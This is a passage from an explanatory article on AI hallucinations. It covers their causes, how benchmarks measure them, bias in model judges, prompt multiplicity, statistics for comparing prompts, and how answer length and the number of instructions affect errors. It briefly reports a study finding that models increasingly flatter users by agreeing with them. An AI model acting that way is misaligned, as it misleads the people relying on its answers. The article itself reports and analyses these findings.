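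Some false statements arise from how a model takes in text. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters, so the prompt contains the information it needs in an inconvenient form. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

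A long context can also lead to false statements. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. As the text grows, more tokens share the same total, and the relevant ones may receive less. Mohsin and colleagues add that models get little training on the far end of a long context, and that the signals that encode a token's position weaken with distance. They conclude that models make effective use of much less text than they can nominally accept.

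Ambiguous wording produces errors that look like misreading. If a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones reflects a reasonable reading of an unclear question. False or incomplete documents can also lead a model to state something untrue, even if it reads them perfectly.

### Building on an earlier error

A model builds on the text it has already written, including any mistakes, so one false statement can lead to another. If an answer wrongly dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, as in the earlier example, a sentence about what happened "two years later" will probably count from 2021. That sentence may be the most probable continuation of the text and still be false. Zhang and colleagues called this effect snowballing in a 2023 paper.

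Training gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In pre-training, it always continues text that people wrote, while in use it continues text that may contain its own errors. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. A model also has less chance to correct itself when it gives its verdict before its reasons, because the reasoning then comes too late to change the verdict and may end up defending it. Experiments on splitting tasks can measure how quickly errors accumulate over many steps.

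### Telling the routes apart from outside

Most users cannot inspect a model's internal activity, but they can change one thing in the prompt and see what happens to the error. The tests below follow from the mechanisms above. All except the one for unfamiliar names either resemble published experiments or follow directly from how models generate text.

| Suspected route | Test | Result that points to it |
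|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Ask for the single fact several times, each in a new conversation | The answers differ, and a stated penalty for errors leads to more abstentions |
| Failed check for unfamiliar names | Put an invented name in place of the real one | The model declines for the invented name but still gives false details about the real one |
| Common association | Ask about each deciding fact separately | The separate answers are right and the combined answer is wrong |
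| Misread context | Cut the prompt down to the passage with the answer | The error disappears, although the model had the passage before |
| Earlier error | Correct the first mistake and let the model continue from there | The later mistake disappears |

None of these tests is conclusive. Identical answers in ten conversations don't prove that the answer is true, because a misconception that is widespread in the training data will also come back every time. If adding documents corrects an error, that doesn't show whether the model was guessing or could already state the fact. Documents correct guesses, but in TrapQA they also corrected nearly all errors about facts that the models could already state.

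Asking a model how sure it is helps identify wrong answers only with some models. In TrapQA, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning reported an average confidence of 84.9 out of 100 for both its correct and wrong answers, while Gemini at low thinking reported 97.4 for correct answers and 76.2 for wrong ones. Automatic detectors also performed poorly. Hu and colleagues ran several on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and scored how well each separated right from wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that read the model's internal activity scored 0.57 to 0.66, and those based on uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. But a checker that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

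*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) divides the causes more coarsely, into errors that come from the prompt, such as those caused by vague or misleading instructions, and errors that come from the model. The car wash question fits neither category well, because its wording is clear enough for a person, but the same model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

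*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into four categories: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. It tests 24 models on 9,448 items, each designed to isolate one category. Methods for reducing hallucination often improved one category but made another worse. An overall hallucination rate can hide this trade-off, because it may fall while one kind of error becomes more common.

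## How are error rates measured, and where do they stand?

A hallucination rate depends on the questions in the test, what the model can read when it answers, the unit in which errors are counted, and who or what judges the answers. In TrapQA, for example, adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the errors models had made on the same questions. Comparing rates from different tests is therefore often meaningless.

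### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, declines 10 and answers 90. Each answer makes five factual claims, for a total of 450. A checker finds 18 false claims, spread over 12 answers. These results give three quite different rates.

| Unit | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 18 / 450 | 4.0% |
| Answers given | 12 / 90 | 13.3% |
| Non-correct answers (wrong answers plus abstentions) | 12 / (12 + 10) | 54.5% |

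The error rate per answer usually rises with answer length. If each claim had an independent 4% chance of being false, 18.5% of answers with five claims would contain an error, and 56% of answers with twenty. The figure in the table is lower than 18.5% because some faulty answers contain more than one false claim.

The rate per non-correct answer measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. This rate can rise when a model improves. A model with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it learns 15 of the facts it used to abstain on, it will have 75 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. Its rate will then be 80%, although it makes as many errors as before.

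Graders must also decide how to score an answer that is right on the main point but wrong on a detail. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people grade the answers of 17 models to 827 questions in Arabic. An answer that addressed the question correctly but added an invented fact counted as non-hallucinated, with a separate label for partial hallucination. A strict count per answer would treat it as an error. Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models draft legal documents, is stricter still, because a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion.

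### Closed-book questions: AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to test models' stored knowledge. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and draw on academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without search or other tools.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the company removed questions that had become too easy along with the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. A grading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct (C), incorrect (I), partial (P) or not attempted (N). The published measures, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them, amount to:

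accuracy = C / (C + I + P + N)

hallucination rate = I / (I + P + N)

net score = 100 · (C − I) / (C + I + P + N)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies deducting points for wrong answers with the argument about guessing described in the previous section.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It fails to answer 21 in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 that it gets wrong, is about 57% (12/21). Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

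Google's Gemini 4 models behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning. The corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Argon are 48% and 4%. The last two columns of the table apply the error penalties of 3 and 9 from the previous section to the same answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

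| Model and setting | Correct, of 100 questions | Wrong, of 100 questions | Hallucination rate (non-correct answers) | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | about 12 | about 57% | 67 | about 43 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | about 5 | 11% | 54 | about 44 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 48 | about 13 | about −91 |
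| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | about 2 | 4% | 46 | about 42 | about 29 |

Fable is the better choice when the penalty for an error is about equal to the credit for a correct answer. At a penalty of 3 it ties with Carbon, and at 9 Argon, which abstains more often, is far ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, since a model might abstain more often if its prompt stated the higher penalty.

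Carbon's rate is lower at its medium setting, where it ties with Argon for the lowest rate on the list, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrongly says the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The 4.2% is a share of the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. If its accuracy at medium were 58%, as it is at high, it would give wrong answers to fewer than 2 questions in 100. The same article says Grok 4.2 hallucinates on "roughly 22%" of questions, but on the spring 2026 list from Artificial Analysis, a Grok 4.20 model's 22% is also a share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

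The rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the list, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

### The same model on a new set of questions

Argon was among the few models that Artificial Analysis tested shortly before and shortly after the change of version. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50%. A month later, on version 1.1, the model's hallucination rate was 4% and its accuracy 48%, so its wrong answers had fallen from about 7.5 to 2 per 100 questions. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

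The corrections to the questions may explain part of this. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A handful of such questions would make little difference to Astra, which had about 19 wrong answers per 100 in September, but could account for a good part of Argon's 7.5. Artificial Analysis has not published a breakdown that would show how much the corrections explain. Errors in the test matter most for the models that make the fewest errors, so small differences in rank among those models are not very reliable.

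Models still improved a lot over the year. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable scored 67 on the newer set of questions, on which most models score lower than on the old one, so comparing it with 13 probably understates the improvement.

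Version 1.1 also has a check for leaked questions, because Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public questions were new then, so few models can have trained on them, and the close match mainly shows that the two parts are equally hard. If models later do better on the public questions, that will suggest they have learned the answers.

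### Answers based on a supplied text

Tests of faithfulness put the facts into the prompt. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents, gives each model a set of articles and asks it to summarize each one using only that article. HHEM, a classifier that Vectara trained, estimates how well the article supports each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below a cut-off. Because HHEM compares the summary only with the article, it can mark a true statement that the model added as a hallucination, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model copied from the article.

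Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, from December 2024, uses documents of up to about 32,000 tokens and a wider range of requests, including questions about the document and requests to rewrite it. Judge models from several companies first disqualify replies that do not address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining replies. The score is the share of replies that pass both checks, averaged over the judges, so higher is better. Without the first check, a model could do well by writing one safe sentence about each document. Vectara's test has a milder version of this problem, because a short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

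According to Voss, Vectara's hallucination rates in July 2026 included 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Vectara had switched to a larger and harder set of documents since October 2025, when The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported 0.7% for an older Gemini model, so that figure comes from a different test. The choice of passages can make an even larger difference, as the far higher rates on the deliberately difficult passages in *FaithBench* show.

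None of these figures are comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. A summary counts as an error if any part of it goes beyond the article, and nearly every model attempts nearly every summary. In AA-Omniscience, a model can avoid all errors by abstaining, and the error rate is calculated only over the questions it did not answer correctly.

### Invented references

Language models now invent references much less often. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford collected 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports that the newest models almost never cited non-existent papers. Nearly half of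 the 50 behaviours had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

Repeating the original prompts allows a direct comparison over time, but developers may have trained their models to answer those prompts correctly. The prompts were public, and some were famous, such as the request to count the letters "r" in "strawberry". The same fault could therefore remain under other wordings.

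Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The rate of fabrication per reference could still have fallen steeply over that time, because the number of cases also grows when more lawyers use chatbots and when judges check citations more carefully. Many of the filings may also come from older models.

### Errors made by the judge

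People graded the answers in *HalluScore*, but most large tests rely on model judges, whose mistakes feed directly into the published rate. Let r be the true share of faulty answers, m the share of faulty answers that the judge misses, and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

measured rate = r · (1 − m) + (1 − r) · f

Suppose 4% of answers are faulty, the judge misses a fifth of them and it flags 5% of the sound ones. The measured rate is 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8%, twice the true rate. If a better prompt halved the true rate to 2%, the measured rate would fall only to 6.5%. People can estimate m and f by grading a sample of answers by hand, and the formula then works backwards:

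r = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

This correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the sets of answers being compared. Model judges tend to favour long answers and answers in their own style or from their own family of models. If a new prompt produces longer, more polished answers, the judge might miss two fifths of the faulty ones instead of one fifth. With 4% of answers still faulty, the measured rate would drop from 8% to 7.2%, and the new prompt would appear to have helped.

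Artificial Analysis uses several safeguards against these biases. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it draws judges from panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge from the panel decides each check, and the same judge decides that check for every model tested. This spreads a judge's preferences across the test but does not remove them. In a test on medical records, the majority of three judges decides. HealthBench, which grades health advice against lists of criteria, uses a score adjusted for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

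Grading short factual answers takes less subjective judgment. The grader in AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.6 Luna, only checks whether a reply matches a reference answer. This makes bias towards its own family less likely, though it does grade other OpenAI models. However, a reference answer doesn't help the grader spot a false detail that the model added to a correct reply.

The errors a judge can catch also depend on what it is given to read. In GDP.pdf, which tests work on long documents, the judge is given the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. The judge in AA-Briefcase is not given the files that an answer cites, and is told not to fail an answer because those files are missing. Both setups suit a test of whether the work meets the criteria, but a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the judge will not notice an invented claim that no criterion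 covers.

### Prompt multiplicity

Even a perfect judge measures only how a model responds to one particular wording. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the options. They found that different prompts gave almost the same accuracy but different answers to individual questions, an effect they call *prompt multiplicity*.

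Their main measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions for which at least two prompt versions lead to different choices. The table shows it for three of the models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT consists of medical questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.09% ± 1.26 | 22.89% | 28.98% ± 0.43 | 52.26% |
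| Pythia-12B | 20.31% ± 0.89 | 19.58% | 28.18% ± 0.39 | 50.07% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.18% ± 1.32 | 18.36% | 28.51% ± 0.62 | 56.40% |

On Med-HALT, accuracy barely changed when questions were reworded, even though more than half of the answers changed at least once. The rewording turned about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Average accuracy varied less on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA, although individual answers varied much more.

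Consistent and inconsistent errors need different treatment. In one example, the model has to choose a drug for a patient who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B switched between options when their order changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues found that common methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they tend to miss consistent errors like this one.

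To separate the two, they calculate a *self-consistency* score for each question, the probability that two randomly chosen prompt versions give the same answer. They call a question prompt-agnostic if its score is at least 0.8. With ten versions, a question just reaches that level if nine answers match and one differs. The models answered 25–30% of the questions in TruthfulQA and Med-HALT correctly, but by this standard they were consistently right on only 15–20%, and their other correct answers depended on the prompt's wording.

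The ambiguity figures of more than half are a poor estimate for current models in free conversation. A question counts if the answer to even one version deviates, so adding versions can raise the figure but never lower it. The three models in the table are also several years old, and with accuracies below 30% on Med-HALT they were probably guessing much of the time. The researchers took each model's answer to be the option with the highest probability per token, which is quite different from how people use a chatbot. Still, for any model, a stable average doesn't show that the individual answers are stable.

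Commercial chatbots' answers also change from one day to the next, which a test on a single day would miss. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

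### Comparing two prompts

Testing whether a change to a prompt reduces hallucinations involves all of these problems on a smaller scale. The most useful step is to test both prompts on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Suppose a developer tries an old and a new prompt on 200 questions and gets these results.

| | New prompt: wrong | New prompt: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
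| **Old prompt: wrong** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Old prompt: not wrong** | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| **Total** | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The share of wrong answers fell from 20% to 14%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Only the 28 questions on which the prompts disagree carry information about the difference. With b for the questions that only the old prompt got wrong, c for those that only the new one got wrong and n for all questions, an approximate 95% interval is

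(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here gives 6 ± 5.1 points, or a reduction of between 0.9 and 11.1 points. Had the developer used a different set of 200 questions for each prompt, the interval would have been 6 ± 7.3 points, which includes no improvement at all. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Even so, the result is imprecise. To narrow the interval to ± 2 points, the developer would need about 1,300 questions.

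The developer should also count correct answers and abstentions. Suppose the old prompt produced 150 correct answers and 10 abstentions, and the new one 145 and 27. The new prompt gives 12 fewer errors but also 5 fewer correct answers, which is worthwhile in a medical setting but perhaps not in a quiz. Errors as a share of responses that weren't correct would drop from 80% to 51%, which makes the change look much larger than 12 fewer errors in 200 questions.

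Because of prompt multiplicity, each question should appear in several wordings. Five wordings of 200 questions produce 1,000 pairs of answers, but treating those pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow, because there are only 200 independent questions. The developer should first average the difference over the wordings of each question, then calculate the interval from the 200 averages. The developer should also test a few wordings of the new instruction if the conclusion is to be about the idea behind it, such as permission to abstain, rather than about one wording that happened to work well.

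The judge should be a different model from the one under test, preferably from another company, and should not be shown which prompt produced which answer. Checking the 28 disagreements by hand takes little time and catches the judge's most damaging mistakes. A random sample of the other 172 is also worth checking, because the judge may have missed the same fault in both answers or overlooked a real difference between them.

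Testing a new prompt only on questions that the old one got wrong can make it seem to reduce errors even if it doesn't. Suppose a model has an even chance of error on each of 100 questions. It will get about 50 wrong the first time. If the developer asks only those again with the same prompt, the model will get about 25 right, so errors will seem to have halved although nothing has changed. *HalluScore* also kept questions that had led models to hallucinate, which makes the test demanding but its error rates a poor guide to those on ordinary questions. To compare prompts, the developer should choose the questions before seeing any answers and set aside a second group that is not used in writing the new prompt.

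## Do narrower questions and shorter answers contain fewer errors?

A user can narrow a request by asking for fewer claims, asking a more specific question, or telling the model that it may decline to answer. Asking for fewer claims reduces the number of errors even if each claim is as likely to be wrong as before.

Suppose an answer consists of n items, such as the entries in a parts list, and each item is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole list is right is then

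P(all right) = pⁿ

If each of n items in a list is independently correct with probability p, the chance that the list contains no errors is pⁿ and the expected number of errors is n(1 − p). For p = 0.9, a ten-item list has about a 35% chance of containing no errors, and the expected number of errors is 1. Asking for only five items raises that chance to 59% and lowers the expected number of errors to 0.5. But each item is still wrong 10% of the time, and the user gets half as many correct items on average. An experiment therefore has to measure the error rate per claim to find out whether a narrower request makes a model more reliable.

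### Errors that occur together

Real errors are rarely independent. If each of the ten items still has a 0.9 chance of being right, the average number of errors per list stays at 1 however the errors are distributed, but the share of lists with no errors can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 0 if every list contains exactly one wrong item, and 90% if a single misreading makes every item wrong in one list out of ten and the other lists are perfect.

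For this reason, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) treat the formula as a guide to intuition in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. They add that when one early mistake spreads to later items, the share of flawless answers can fall below pⁿ. This can happen if p is measured by testing items singly, because the spreading mistake then lowers the accuracy of each item in the full answer. If p is measured from the full answers, clustered errors normally leave more answers flawless than the formula predicts.

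In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models use a manual to work out which wires to cut, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut and 52% of the time when it required five. If each cut had independently succeeded 79% of the time, the success rate for five would have been 31%. A team that had agreed on a way of communicating for the first cut could use it again for the rest. Each combination of model and task had only nine trials, so the figures are rough.

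### Longer answers about the same subject

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on length, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, without access to outside sources, to write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from around 100 words to around 500.

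A program split each answer into single facts and looked for each one on a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, the program ran one Google search, and if the search didn't support it either, the program counted the fact as an error. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 89.31% of 786 facts.

In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% in the shortest answers to 96.9% in the longest. Shorter answers had a lower error rate per claim, but they contained fewer errors mostly because they made fewer claims. If both lengths contain the same number of facts per word, a 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one. Length accounts for a factor of 5, and the higher error rate for a factor of 1.7. Cutting the biography to 100 words would remove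 about 88% of the errors and 79% of the correct facts.

### Why later claims are worse

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, all on biographies.

The researchers also tested whether errors build on each other. A wrong fact made the next one slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no effect beyond that. They then falsified the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. Accuracy went from 92.01% to 91.50% in the second sentence, and from 90.79% to 91.17% across everything after the first sentence. This shows that errors don't generally spread through a biography, but it is weaker evidence against snowballing, because little in an actor's career follows from his date of birth.

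Accuracy might also fall simply because the text is getting longer. In a test of this, the model wrote a section on the person's early life and then a 200-word section on their career. When the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, accuracy in the career section barely changed, going from 92.50% to 92.26%. Current models can read far more than a few hundred words, so this result doesn't show whether accuracy falls in very long contexts.

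The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two, and the researchers combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Splitting the words between two topics raised accuracy for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, accuracy rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. The unaltered biographies are also consistent with this explanation, since 97.08% of the facts in their first sentences were correct. A user who wants 400 words may therefore get fewer errors by asking for a broad overview than for everything about one period.

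The program may exaggerate the decline, because one web search is less likely to confirm an obscure fact than a well-known one, and longer answers probably contain more obscure facts. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one model, from 2024, and inferred from its output alone that it had exhausted its knowledge.

### When brevity causes errors

A demand for a short answer can also increase errors. The evidence comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems. It uses questions from satirical articles and similar sources, on the assumption that models may have seen such stories in training. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model replied that Italy was ready to send its Carabinieri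 under a confidential agreement.

The researchers added an instruction to be concise, such as to answer "in a few words", to some of the 876 test questions. The others had a neutral instruction or none. Three model judges decided by majority vote whether each reply presented the satirical story as fact. Of 17 models, 11 did significantly worse with the concise instructions, including all three Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The largest drops were about 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided presenting the story as fact 84% of the time with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

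Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the effect to a lack of room. A good rebuttal has to name the false assumption, say why it is wrong and supply the correct information, so a model limited to a few words must either invent a short answer or appear unhelpful. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the judges also accepted a reply that the model knew of no such event, which fits into a few words. An instruction to answer in a few words may also imply that a short factual answer exists. A developer could test the two explanations by asking for a brief answer that points out any false assumption. If errors dropped while the answers stayed short, lack of room would not be the main cause.

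These results are compatible with those on biographies. Brevity has been shown to reduce factuality errors in the details of an answer, but to increase them when the question rests on a false premise. When GPT-4o shortens a biography, it leaves out details it is less sure of. A false premise, however, is the core of the answer, so shortening removes the correction and leaves the false claim.

Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models of 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a long description of a fictional universe and asked them to confirm false statements about it, such as that a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gave 412 thousand. The models agreed with the false figure in at most 8.3%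 of cases under any condition. That is encouraging, but the correct figure was in the context and the models did not have to be brief, so we still don't know whether brevity leads to more errors in newer models.

### One question at a time

A more specific question can be easier to answer even when it asks for the same fact. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on factual questions, asked both alone and as part of a more complex query. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "When was Einstein born?" but gets the date wrong when writing about his life. Across 600 queries, answers differed systematically between the two settings. The TrapQA questions about scientists showed a similar pattern.

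A specific question can prevent factuality errors about things the model has learned, but it helps less when the model never learned the fact. The answer also covers only what the user thought to ask, and the question can introduce a false premise. For example, "In which year did she win the Nobel Prize?" assumes that she won it.

Putting several unrelated questions in one prompt may also cause the answers to affect each other. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, recommends asking one question per call when cost is no concern. It cites Stureborg and colleagues (2024), who found that models show an anchoring bias in prompts with several questions, meaning that one answer pulls others towards it.

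However, *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that reasoning models' accuracy stayed stable or rose modestly when a prompt batched several questions from the same dataset, and that the models used significantly fewer reasoning tokens. The prompt also told them to plan ahead and answer efficiently, so batching alone may not explain the reduction in tokens.

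### Many items and one total

Models do worse when they have to combine their answers. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on eight simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They kept only items that every model got right when given them one at a time. Each model then received between 2 and 2,000 of these items in one prompt and had to give a total, such as the number of positive reviews.

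Success rates fell slightly until lists reached somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then collapsed. At 1,000 items no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 all were below 20%. Part of this drop is expected because the chance of judging every item correctly is pⁿ, which shrinks as the list grows. A model that judges 99.9% of items correctly would get through only 37% of 1,000-item lists without a mistake, although two opposite mistakes can cancel out in a total. But when Chen and colleagues had twelve of the cheaper models list their answer for every item, some failed runs contained many errors. In runs with at least one wrong item, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong items and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5.

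The number of items affected success rates more than the amount of text did. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising the average length from about 136 to 326 tokens, success rates hardly changed. Developers who split large jobs by token count may therefore be using the wrong measure. They also can't rely on the output to include a warning. The model left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and only 27 of those 171 outputs included a suggestion to work in batches.

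These failures are mostly faithfulness errors, because the items are in the prompt and the total doesn't match them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether smaller batches fix these errors. *Batch Prompting* scores each question separately, so one mistake doesn't affect the scores of the other answers. This makes its result easier to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues.

### Many instructions at once

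Each added instruction is another chance for an error, just as each added item is. Huang and colleagues classify failure to follow an instruction as a faithfulness error, although a failure such as leaving out a requested paragraph is not a false statement.

The formula pⁿ can accurately predict how often a model follows all n of its instructions, but p itself falls as n grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and used a program to check each one. Multiplying the success rates of instructions given alone produced predictions for ten instructions that were off by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.02 when the rates were measured with the other instructions present. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to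 a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was its only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others.

A model judge can miss many failures to follow instructions. With ten instructions, 21.3% of answers met all of them when checked by a program, compared with 65.7% when judged by GPT-4o.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) extended the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, and up to twelve constraints. The average rate at which models met each constraint fell gradually, roughly as 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for k constraints. The chance of meeting all of them fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the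 text. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentences.

When prompts had eight constraints, models met 40.7% of individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of prompts. Raising 0.407 to the eighth power gives 0.08%, which seems to contradict independence. Much of the gap probably arises because the average mixes strong and weak models, and easy and hard constraints. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another never does. Their average is 45%, and 0.45⁸ is 0.2%. But the stronger model meets all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so the two models average 21.5%. Using a benchmark's average p in the formula can therefore greatly underestimate how often a good model meets every constraint.

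Models do better when the instructions are simpler. Eliav asked models for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned a particular word. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
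| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

When given 40 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 24% of its essays. That figure would have been about 77% if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10 rules. Its reliability fell even though the added rules were easier than the ones every essay had to follow.

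A model given too many instructions to follow them all can still follow many of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test in which 20 models had to fit up to 500 given words into a business report. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them, and at high counts most errors were omissions. In Kutomanov's own measurements, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle at most 37 to 38 word-replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

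None of these experiments included a rule such as "state only what the document supports". A prompt with dozens of formatting rules probably makes a model more likely to ignore that rule too, but this is an inference. Removing rules loses whatever benefit they provided, and spreading them over several turns may lose less. In the coding tasks of *SWE-IF* (2025), most leading models scored below 50 when they had to satisfy three or more instructions together, and models followed instructions better when these arrived over several turns. The next section examines another option, using separate calls for separate steps.

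### Permission to abstain

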